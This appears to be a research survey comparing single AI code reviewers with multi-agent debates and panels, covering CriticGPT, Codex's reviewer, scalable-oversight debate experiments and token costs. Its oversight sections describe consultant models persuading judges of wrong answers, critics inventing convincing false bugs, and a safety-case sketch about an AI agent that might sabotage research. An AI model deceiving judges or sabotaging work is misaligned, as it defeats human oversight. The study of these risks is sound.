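Debate failed in different ways for Qwen and Ministral. Qwen's agents adopted the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, and on the science questions 90% of a team ended up agreeing, compared with 82% when the agents revised alone. Limiting each agent to two peers instead of nine reduced this conformity only slightly. Ministral's agents became confused, and in mathematics an agent that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading its peers' responses. At least one Ministral agent found the right answer to 53% of the mathematics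 problems, but the team answered only 21% correctly. Debate doesn't explain the whole gap, because a vote without debate also loses some right answers that only one or two agents have found.

The experiment used small models with no assigned roles and cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens. An agent can't check a calculation that has been cut off, so it has to rely mostly on how many peers agree and how confident they claim to be. The experiment is strong evidence against debates in which agents only show each other their answers, but much weaker evidence about a critic that has to cite a line of code.

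Newer models may have the opposite weakness and rarely change their answers after discussion. Qian ran committees of two or three models, including the GPT-5.6 family, on 50 questions of political and social opinion. Each member first chose an answer alone, then argued with the others under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement, depending on the committee, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet members' first and last choices were the same in 92% to 97% of cases.

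Opinion questions have no correct answer and no code to run, so the models had little reason to change their answers. A failing test might well change them more. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about prompts that tell a reviewer to attack. A transcript full of objections may look like careful scrutiny even when every agent ends with the verdict it started with. In that case, the team could have pooled the initial verdicts and saved the expense of the debate.

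### Coding tasks and research papers

Two studies come closer to code review. *Enhancing LLM Performance Through Debate* (Chun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted Liang and colleagues' design to four coding tasks: predicting a program's output, predicting which input produced a given output, translating code between programming languages, and summarising what code does. Three agents answer in turn, and each must state whether it agrees with those before it and why. A judge then picks the most acceptable response by criteria specific to the task, such as whether a translation preserves what the program does, and passes it to the next stage.

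Chun and colleagues report that debate performed strongly in some cases. They compared it with earlier techniques and with prompts to a single agent, so it is unclear how much of any gain came from having three attempts. Their analysis of failures is more useful. They read the logs of all 786 debates that had underperformed, sorted them by the pattern of the argument, and designed two remedies, both of which limit the conversation. One ends the debate as soon as a valid answer appears, so that further discussion can't spoil a good answer. The other restarts a debate that has got stuck, which removes the unproductive exchange from the agents' context, much as a new session does for a reviewer.

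Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, tested a task that is closer in form to code review, because the output is a list of criticisms and the person who wrote the work judges their value. They built two debate tools and expected them to win. They asked economists to rank three AI reports on the economists' own papers by how useful each was for improving the paper. One report came from a single pass by a frontier model and the other two from the debate tools. The reports had the same length and template, and the economists didn't know which was which. The test covered 44 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies.

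The economists preferred the single pass. On a scale from first to third place, they ranked it 0.66 places better than one debate tool (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 better than the other (0.16 to 0.95), although the second tool used roughly thirty times as many tokens. Havranek and Irsova had registered their plan in advance and had hoped for the opposite result, so they are unlikely to have biased the test in favour of the single pass.

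Giving every report the same length could have put debate at a disadvantage, because a tool that found more problems had no more room to describe them. The ranking also measures how useful a report seemed, and an author may find a correct criticism unhelpful once the paper is finished. In code review, a developer can run the code to check whether a finding is true.

Havranek and Irsova then had three AI models judge the reports. Gemini, the only judge whose model family had not written any of them, ranked a debate report first. The AI judges also nearly always ranked the journal's real referee report last, while economists who remembered that report usually ranked it first. A team relying on Gemini would have adopted the tool that users liked less. These results are a reason to trust rankings of AI code reviewers less, since most comparisons rely on model graders.

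*DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that favors conferring. In its system for finding weaknesses in scientific papers, agents playing the paper's author argue with reviewer agents about every proposed weakness. The system produced more valid and more specific criticisms than existing methods on two benchmarks. But it also has a component that learned from human reviews which weaknesses matter most, and it shows users only the most severe ones. Some of its advantage may come from that selection.

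### Eighteen specialists against one prompt

*When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of one agent with several on code review. It started with two published multi-agent systems. One, CodeAgent (2024), gives agents different roles in writing review comments and revising the code. Li and colleagues dropped it because its released version produced many comments unrelated to the patch. Leaving it out probably made the comparison fairer to multi-agent systems.

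The other system is Hydra Reviewer, from 2025. It has 18 agents, each responsible for one aspect of code quality, such as correctness, performance, security or variable naming. Each agent drafts a comment, then removes anything irrelevant to its aspect. Another model filters the 18 comments and combines them into one review. The baseline was a single agent whose prompt contained all 18 agents' instructions.

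Li and colleagues built a second pair of systems from agents that can call tools. Some tools predict defects, suggest repairs, spot poor structure or check formatting, and others retrieve the surrounding code. In the single-agent version, one agent had all the tools. In the multi-agent version, specialists shared the tools for reading the code but divided up those for finding problems. Each specialist could pass control to another or finish the review itself.

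All four systems ran on GPT-4o-mini and reviewed the same 328 Java patches, which Li and colleagues drew at random from a public collection. Model graders scored each review from 1 to 10 for how concise, clear and relevant it was. They counted a review as accurate if it correctly identified issues without errors or irrelevant content, and as valid if it contained an explicit request for a change that would improve the patch.

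| System | Concise | Clear | Relevant | Accurate | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra Reviewer, 18 specialists | 6.28 | 7.97 | 8.27 | 48.6% | 89.3% |
| One agent with all 18 instructions | 7.42 | 8.68 | 8.72 | 55.8% | 94.7% |
| Several agents with tools | 6.68 | 8.22 | 8.23 | 74.9% | 79.6% |
| One agent with all the tools | 6.87 | 8.61 | 8.56 | 63.6% | 97.8% |

The single prompt beat Hydra Reviewer on every measure, and its advantages in concision, clarity and relevance were statistically significant. Its seven-point lead in accuracy is less certain, because the margin of error is nearly eight points if the two sets of reviews are treated as separate samples.

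With tools, the single agent again wrote clearer and more relevant reviews, but the multi-agent version was accurate more often (74.9% vs. 63.6%). Li and colleagues call the single agent "slightly" less accurate and conclude that multi-agent reviews are no more accurate overall. This understates the 11-point gap, which is unlikely to be due to chance because the margin of error on the difference is about seven points.

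The multi-agent version lost much of this advantage because only 79.6% of its reviews asked for a useful change. The prompts may be partly responsible. The single agent had to identify issues and propose solutions, while some of the specialists, including the one that looks for defects, only had to decide whether there was a problem and explain the decision. If such a specialist finished the review, it could correctly state that the patch looked safe and suggest nothing.

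A developer wants reviews that are both accurate and valid, and the published percentages give a range for the share that were both. For the single agent with tools, the range is narrow, from 61.4% to 63.6%, because almost all of its reviews were valid. For the multi-agent version, it is 54.5% to 74.9%. The multi-agent version may therefore have produced a larger or smaller share of usable reviews than the single agent, depending on how many of its accurate reviews were also valid.

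Li and colleagues also tested whether the reviews led to better code. They gave each review to a program that revises patches, and had 18 model graders, one for each aspect of quality, count the remaining problems. Patches revised after Hydra Reviewer's comments had significantly more problems in 15 of the 18 categories than those revised after the single agent's. In the category closest to ordinary bugs, which covers whether the code does what it should, the graders counted 1.64 problems per patch with Hydra Reviewer and 0.94 with the single prompt. The two versions with tools were about equal.

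In another test, the systems revised the code themselves in response to comments written by people. The single prompt left fewer problems than Hydra Reviewer in 14 categories, but Hydra Reviewer did slightly better on whether the code does what it should, leaving 0.76 problems per patch against the single prompt's 0.82. The single agent with tools matched its multi-agent counterpart in 16 categories and did better in two.

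The graders are one reason for caution. When two experienced Java developers counted the problems in 100 patches, the correlation between their counts and the graders' ranged from 0.40 to 0.68 across categories. An unreliable grader can still detect a large difference between systems, but small differences mean little. GPT-4o-mini is also far behind the models that companies now use for code review, and a stronger model might make better use of either arrangement.

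A more basic problem is that none of the five scoring measures counts the bugs a review missed. A review that correctly reports one trivial problem and overlooks a serious bug can get full marks for accuracy, while a review with eight correct findings and one mistake counts as only partly accurate. This favours reviewers that report little. The 18 specialists are meant to broaden coverage, so the study did not fully measure their intended benefit.

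The agents also did not debate. Hydra Reviewer's specialists never see one another's comments, and in the version with tools the agents hand work over without arguing about it. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether to divide a review among specialists, as Cloudflare does, and not whether reviewers should challenge one another. Dividing the work seems to bring little or no benefit on small patches. The patches must have been small, since the single prompt used only about 1,600 tokens on average, including the instructions, the code and the answer. A model can easily attend to all of a text that short.

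### When a message is worth reading

Dividing the work makes more sense when the text is too long for one agent. *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* (2026) cites an earlier system, MARG, which split research papers too long for one model's context among several agents. With MARG, 29% of comments were generic, compared with 60% from a single GPT-4 agent. Each MARG agent had read pages that the others had not, so its messages gave them new information, whereas every agent in Li and colleagues' test could read the whole patch.

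The same difference appears in the debates on code. Conferring helped most when an agent brought back information the others did not have. In the team with 22 services, that was code outside the diff that used a supposedly unused component. In Qiu and Gill's matplotlib case, it was a different function, which the reviewer could open and check. Debate went badly when the messages contained only a verdict and a general argument. Qiu and Gill's agents scored better once their prompts required evidence from the code.

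In most of the exam-style tests, agents had no way to gather new information to share. Every copy of the model had the same question, the same training and no tools, so an agent could learn from a peer's message only what another sample from the same model had produced. A vote already captures most of that information. These tests are therefore a good guide to a common, cheap design in which several copies of a model read the same diff and then discuss it, but not to reviewers that can run code and search a repository.

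Even agents that have evidence to share may not need a debate to share it. A reviewer can attach the failing input to its finding, and a verifier can run that input without reading anyone's opinion. Debate adds only the reviewer's chance to reply when the verifier can't reproduce the bug. Researchers could fairly easily measure how often such a reply keeps a real bug from being dismissed and how often it persuades the verifier to accept a false alarm. They could apply Bertalanič and Fortuna's design to pull requests with known bugs, keeping the reviewers, tools and number of revisions the same in each condition and either showing or withholding the other agents' messages.

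## CriticGPT, and critics and debates that help a human judge

A review can also help a person judge code that they couldn't reliably check alone. The person still has to tell the review's real findings from its false ones, so finding bugs is not enough. If a developer dismisses a correct warning about line 6 of the shop function, the bug ships just as it would have without the warning. Such a review succeeds if the person reaches the right verdict more often with it than without it.

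Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the wider problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer fully evaluate. OpenAI faced this problem when training ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid trainers compare a model's answers and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. If trainers overlook a bug, the model may learn to write more code like it. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT improved, its mistakes became subtler and harder for trainers to spot. OpenAI therefore trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out errors in code. CriticGPT is now old, but the study tested a critic and a person working together, unlike most of the experiments on AI review described so far.

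### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that reads a question and an answer, then comments on passages it quotes from the answer. In one example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called `/safedir`. Its code checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT pointed out that an attacker could get past this check with a similarly named directory.

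The training had four main steps:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had caught it in code review.
2. The same contractor rates several critiques of the altered code, including their own description of the bug.
3. OpenAI trains a reward model on these ratings, so that it can predict how highly a person would rate a new critique.
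4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic until it writes critiques that the reward model scores highly.

OpenAI asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this requirement, but the requirement made the bugs noticeably subtler.

Inserting bugs makes critiques easier to judge, because a contractor who knows where the bug is can tell whether a critique found it. Without a known bug, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained without the inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests. Knowing about one bug doesn't help the contractor check a critique's other claims, though, so the reward model may still have learned to favour some false claims that sounded convincing.

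### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

The researchers tested the critic on new inserted bugs and on natural bugs that ChatGPT had made and a trainer had already caught. For comparison, contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT wrote their own critiques. They had a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each critique, and could run the code.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, though the paper shows the catch rates only in a chart, without exact numbers. Raters who didn't know the source of each critique preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also missed fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a larger model without the special training would need about 30 times the initial training compute to match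 it.

CriticGPT had practised on bugs like these, so the natural bugs are a fairer test. Its advantage there was smaller:

| Comparison on natural bugs | Raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% |

The last row is the source of OpenAI's claim that people with CriticGPT's help outperform those without it 60% of the time. The figure is the share of comparisons in which another trainer preferred the assisted critique, so 50% would mean no difference. It doesn't mean that people with CriticGPT's help catch 60% more bugs.

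McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser degree because they didn't know particular libraries or the bugs were hard. In the training data, human critiques averaged about 126 tokens and model critiques about 310. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, so the models' advantage may come as much from thoroughness as from a better understanding of the code. The researchers also accept that some people could surely outperform the models.

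The longer lists contained more mistakes. CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, but less often than ChatGPT. After finding the real flaw in the `/safedir` example, it warned that opening the file only for reading could cause vulnerabilities, which greatly overstated the problem.

In the test of people working with CriticGPT, the contractors started from its comments and could keep, edit or delete them and add their own. They mostly checked CriticGPT's comments, often keeping or deleting them and less often adding new ones. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. These critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but more than those of people working alone. The contractors may have added little because CriticGPT had left little to find, or because a list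 that looked finished discouraged them from searching further.

A person had already caught every natural bug in this test, so the test can't show whether a critic finds natural errors that people miss. In an experiment that comes closer to testing this, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a trainer had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated supposedly flawless answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

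The two percentages can't be compared directly, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it flagged a quarter of all the answers, for example, it would have led to lower ratings for 6% of the total, the same share as a second person. The result still suggests that a critic can help people see where to look. But some of the lower ratings may be mistakes, because a critique can convince a contractor of a problem that doesn't exist.

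### Trading missed bugs against invented ones

OpenAI could make CriticGPT's critiques longer or shorter without retraining it. It used a search method called Force Sampling Beam Search, which makes the model write more comments than it otherwise would and then chooses among the results. The program begins each critique with a marker that forces the model to quote a passage of the code and comment on it. The model writes four versions, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best two. It then forces another comment onto each of these, again in four versions. After four rounds there are 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28 candidate critiques, and the program picks the one with the highest value of

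score = reward + m × number of quoted passages

The number m sets how much the program favours long critiques. Suppose one candidate has two comments and a reward of 1.0, while another has four comments and a reward of 0.7. The shorter one scores higher when m is 0.1 (1.2 to 1.1), but the longer one scores higher when m is 0.2 (1.5 to 1.4). In the main results, OpenAI used a middle setting that produced about four comments per critique.

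Higher settings gave more comprehensive critiques but also more false claims. A panel of reviewers faces the same tradeoff when it sets the number of votes a finding needs, but this method requires only one critic. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting leads to the best decisions by trainers. People working with CriticGPT produced critiques with fewer false claims than the search alone did at the same level of comprehensiveness.

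Without the search, CriticGPT was sometimes less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs. The researchers say this is because its training had made it more cautious and because it had received less training overall than ChatGPT. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall.

### Experiments that measured the verdict

Most of these results concern the quality of critiques. Better critiques may not lead to better decisions, and the researchers measured the effect on decisions directly in only one setting. In several experiments using difficult problems like those in programming contests, they paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Giving them critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their accuracy.

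The critic couldn't spot the bugs, but McAleese and colleagues suspect that the contest was uneven, because ChatGPT had to attempt these problems many times to produce a correct solution, while the critic had one attempt at each critique. The critic was also an early version without the search method, and a stronger one might have done better. Still, the result shows that a critic can help trainers write better reviews of everyday code and be of little use on the code where they most need help.

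CriticGPT supports part of the case for using a single reviewer rather than a debate. It was in effect a fresh-context reviewer with special training, and the comparison with ChatGPT shows that training improved such a reviewer. However, the study didn't test debate between critics, self-review, or pooling several critics, and the researchers mention that a debate might explain problems to people better than a single critique. The code was also short, with answers averaging 300 to 400 tokens, and the critic couldn't open other files.

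### The reviewer OpenAI built for Codex

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a later OpenAI reviewer that avoids some of these limits. It reasons before it answers, searches the whole codebase and runs code. OpenAI trained it as part of the models behind Codex, the company's coding agent. The researchers write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for practical use.

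People evaluated GPT-5's reviews of recent changes to open-source projects. When it saw only the diff, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Access to the codebase and the ability to run code reduced the false alarms and helped it catch more critical problems. Training it specifically for review improved the results further. A team that can't train its own model can still get the gains from codebase access and running code by giving an ordinary model those tools.

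The trainers who used CriticGPT were paid to read its critiques, whereas developers can ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. They want each finding to be worth reading, by this measure:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose missing a real bug would lose 60 minutes later, checking the finding takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The finding is worth reporting if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If missing the bug would lose only 10 minutes, the chance has to exceed 75%. So a reviewer should report a suspected security flaw on weaker evidence than a suspected mistake in a personal script.

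The researchers warn against using the same model to review code for people and to provide the training signal for a code-writing model. During training, an automated check can be oversensitive and may have extra information about the task. A reviewer for developers often has to infer what they wanted, and they lose trust in it if it raises too many issues.

When the reviewer comments on changes inside OpenAI, the author responds with a code change 52.7% of the time. OpenAI also reports rates of 46% for comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for those written by people. Developers evidently find many of the comments worth acting on. OpenAI's figures, like Anthropic's, don't include recall.

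In Codex, the same model writes and reviews the code, so the reviewer may share the writer's blind spots. On a set of known problems in OpenAI's own code, the reviewer found a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in code written by Codex. Shared blind spots could explain this, but Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. They had confirmed the known problems from an earlier reviewer's comments, so the set leaves out any that reviewer missed.

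In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz says the aim is for people's ability to verify code to grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. An AI reviewer could work against this aim if developers stop checking code themselves, and OpenAI's account calls this over-reliance a serious risk. Reports of positive reactions and fewer later bug fixes don't rule out over-reliance, because developers could be happy with a review they trust too much.

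OpenAI also publishes a simpler version in *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, which tells developers to run Codex with a ready-made prompt and recommends GPT-5.5. The prompt describes the code as a "change made by another engineer", even though Codex may have written it. Judging by the findings of Khullar and colleagues, this wording probably matters less than running the review in a new session.

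### Critics that learn from test results

Ratings by contractors are expensive, and contractors can be fooled. More recent work on training critics mostly replaces these ratings with tests. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) reward a critic when a separate, fixed model uses its feedback to produce better code. This raised the share of programs that passed their tests by up to 106.1% in relative terms (a rise from 10% to about 21% would be a gain of that size). The critic also improved code by models stronger than the one it had trained with.

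*ExecuCritic* (2026) describes training the critic and the coding model together. The critic writes a comment and a score from 0 to 1. It learns from the coding model's latest programs, so it can learn to recognise new kinds of mistake as that model's mistakes change. CriticGPT, by contrast, learned to overlook kinds of error that were rare among the bugs people inserted.

In *Critique-Coder* (2025), a single model learns both to write code and to judge whether a solution is correct. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than a version trained only on writing code. Training only on judging code gave worse results than training only on writing it. LiveCodeBench scores the programs a model writes, so the result shows that practice at criticism can help a model write code, but it is little evidence of how good the criticism is.

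A critic can also be much smaller than the agent it advises. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained small critics on examples from Claude Opus 4.6. While a larger agent works, the critic points out errors, suggests a general strategy and warns when the agent is running out of budget. This improved the share of issues that six coding agents resolved on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6% to 16.0%.

All these systems improve one critic instead of adding more, so they are an alternative to both debates and panels. None of the results compares improving one critic with adding more, and all of them measure code or the agents that write it. Training a critic on tests doesn't reward it for explaining a bug clearly to a person. It also doesn't teach the critic about requirements that the tests don't cover, such as one that comes from the old front page, which still links to page 0 of the shop.

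### Why opposing debaters might help a weaker judge

When a single critic makes a claim that is hard to check, the person has to decide whether to trust it. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a solution. If the person can't judge whether a criticism is correct, another agent can criticise it, and so on until the dispute reaches a point the person can judge. Their proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

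"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One agent suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The person doesn't need to consider every advantage of every destination, because the agents follow one line of argument and each has a reason to raise the strongest objection it can find.

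Irving and colleagues use a comparison with the theory of computation to show how far this could extend a judge's abilities. Let H be a judge who can carry out only quick checks, q a question and x a proposed answer with its supporting argument. With one agent, the judge can settle questions of the form

there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts

With an opponent who replies y, the form becomes

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts

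For code, x could be a patch and y an input that might break it. A correct patch handles every input the opponent can offer, so the opponent can show that a patch is faulty with a single failing input, such as 45 products and page 3. The judge doesn't have to search for that input. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With enough turns, a judge limited to quick checks can decide any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if that would take impractically long.

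For example, suppose two agents disagree about the state of a program after 1,024 steps. The first agent states what it was after 512 steps, and the opponent says which half contains the error. They repeat this with the chosen half. After ten rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can work out by hand. The method requires a program that behaves the same way every time, and the general proof assumes that both agents argue perfectly. Irving and colleagues present the mathematics as an analogy and leave open whether people and real models behave this way.

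The first experiment used a simple image classifier as the judge. It had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, chosen by two agents arguing for different digits. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The agents couldn't alter the pixels they revealed, and the researchers stress that debate is useless if agents can falsify the evidence.

### When the judge can't see the source

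The most cited evidence that debate helps people is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they couldn't read. Two copies of a model that had the story argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly.

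The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Choosing more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, where a single model argues for an answer and no opponent challenges it. In a debate, a more persuasive opponent can expose a wrong answer. If the same held for code, debate would become more useful as models got better at defending bad patches.

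*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. A developer who merges a coding agent's pull request after reading the agent's own account of it is in the same position. The paper cites work by Michael and colleagues in which consultants caused many human errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. A fresh-context reviewer already gives the developer an independent view, so debate has to improve on that review, not just on the agent's own account.

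The reading test also depended heavily on the judges being unable to read the story, whereas a developer can usually open the code. Khan and colleagues expect their results to apply only where debaters can provide evidence that the judge can verify, such as the marked quotations.

### When the judge can see the answer

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with weaker models standing in for human judges. In the coding task, the judge had to choose between two short Python programs that a model had written to solve a school mathematics problem, only one of which gave the right answer. This is much simpler than reviewing a change to a large project, and the judges could not run the programs.

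Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. But on the reading tasks, judges did best when they read the article themselves. On the tasks where judge and debaters had the same information, including the Python one, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Debate significantly improved GPT-3.5's performance as a judge but not Gemini Pro 1.0's, and the weakest judge did better without it. Reducing the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

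The researchers read 24 transcripts in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error, often even after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other's argument.

Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, as a coding agent chooses which patch to submit. The consultant convinced judges about as easily when its answer was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued against the consultant, judges were much better at noticing a wrong answer, but they also rejected somewhat more correct ones. A team using debate to review code would have to decide whether stopping more bad patches is worth delaying some good ones.

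### Debates about contest programs

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the test closest to code review. A strong model wrote and defended a solution, another copy acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree with the solution, so it never had to attack code it thought was right. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the model that wrote the solution.

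The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct solutions and for recognising incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Contest code | +14.0 |
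| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Contest code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Contest code | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 |

Of the three pairs that improved, only one did so on code, and its gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In all three, judges approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. The critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input that made the program fail.

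According to Elasky and colleagues, a pair improves only when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked the solutions much less often once a critic was involved, and treated its opinion as evidence. Five pairs are too few to confirm this explanation, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of these conditions from that of the models' general ability.

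Their other main finding was that the judge did just as well without the rebuttals, when it saw only the solution and the critic's first assessment. Nearly all the benefit of debate therefore came from one independent critique. This setup is much like CriticGPT's, with a model in place of the human judge. The result also fits Kenton and colleagues' finding that extra rounds made no difference.

Weak judges may do better when models collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With one pair of models, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but lost to it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger judges. The paper suggests that weak judges find a jointly resolved answer easier to check than two sophisticated arguments. But a weak judge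 would have little protection if both models agreed on a wrong answer.

Tests that use models as judges may also underestimate how much debate helps people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recorded judges' beliefs before each debate, to separate what they learned from what they already knew. The questions were about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped people, especially those who were less confident beforehand. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setup, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The study didn't include code, so its results may not help much in predicting how a programmer responds to arguments about a patch.

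### What would have to hold for code review

These findings carry over only if the developer is in a similar position to the judges who benefited. Khan and colleagues' judges couldn't see the story, but a developer can read the diff and run the tests. The nearest equivalent is a change too large or unfamiliar to read in full, such as the 183-file change reviewed by the team with 22 services. Debaters could point the developer to the few lines that matter in such a change, and each could supply important context the other left out.

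The critic also has to be better than the developers at judging whether the code works. A team can test this as Elasky and colleagues suggest, by having both judge the same patches with known outcomes. If the critic does no better than the developers, its objections are unlikely to improve their decisions. An experienced developer on a familiar codebase may well be the better judge, while someone new to the project may gain a lot from the critic.

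To replace Khan and colleagues' marked quotations, debaters would need other evidence that the developer can check, such as a failing input. Many findings don't come with one. A debater can claim in one sentence that a function might fail under heavy load, and refuting that could take perhaps a day, so the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie doesn't hold for this kind of claim.

The debates in these experiments also started with a definite question, usually with two possible answers, whereas a code reviewer starts with a diff and no list of suspected bugs. A debate could help a developer decide whether a reported bug is real or whether to merge a patch, but a reviewer has to find the bug first, which is what CriticGPT was trained to do.

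Supporters of debate can reply that the experiments with Khan, Kenton and Elasky's methods tested models that had not been trained to debate, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed training agents through debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what such training would require for an AI agent that might sabotage research inside an AI company. The agent must become good at debating, success at debating must make it mostly honest, it must stay honest in use, and the setting must tolerate some errors. The last requirement is hard to meet for code where one missed vulnerability could expose every customer's data. For models available now, the evidence favours giving the developer one independent critique that includes something they can check, and it doesn't yet show that a rebuttal would improve the developer's decision.

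## What each design costs

A rebuttal costs money and adds waiting time whether or not it improves the decision. Model providers charge separately for input tokens, which a model reads, and output tokens, which it writes, and output tokens cost about five times as much at current prices. A model keeps no data between calls, so before each turn in a debate, the program has to send the agent the code again, along with everything the agents have written so far.

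### The token bill

Suppose n agents debate for R rounds. The code and instructions come to A tokens, each answer is m tokens long, and every agent reads the full history before it replies. By round r the history contains n × (r − 1) answers, so each agent reads A + n × m × (r − 1) tokens in that round. Adding up the rounds and multiplying by the number of agents gives

input = n × [R × A + n × m × R(R − 1)/2]

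output = n × R × m

In a debate over a pull request with 20,000 tokens of code, three agents might each write a 1,000-token answer in each of three rounds. Each agent would read 20,000 tokens in round one, 23,000 in round two and 26,000 in round three, for a total of 69,000. Together, the agents would read 207,000 tokens and write 9,000.

One fresh-context reviewer would read 20,000 tokens and write 1,000. Three independent reviewers would read 60,000 between them, and an agent that merges their reports would read the code and the three reports, another 23,000. That makes 83,000 tokens of input and 4,000 of output.

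Mint's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol arrive in GitHub Copilot with smarter coding* gives OpenAI's prices for November 2026. Per million tokens, GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 for input and $10 for output, and the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40.

| Design | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost with Sol | Cost with Astra | Multiple of one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20,000 | 1,000 | $0.05 | $0.20 | 1 |
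| Three independent reviewers and a merger | 83,000 | 4,000 | $0.21 | $0.82 | 4.1 |
| Debate, three agents and three rounds | 207,000 | 9,000 | $0.50 | $2.02 | 10.1 |

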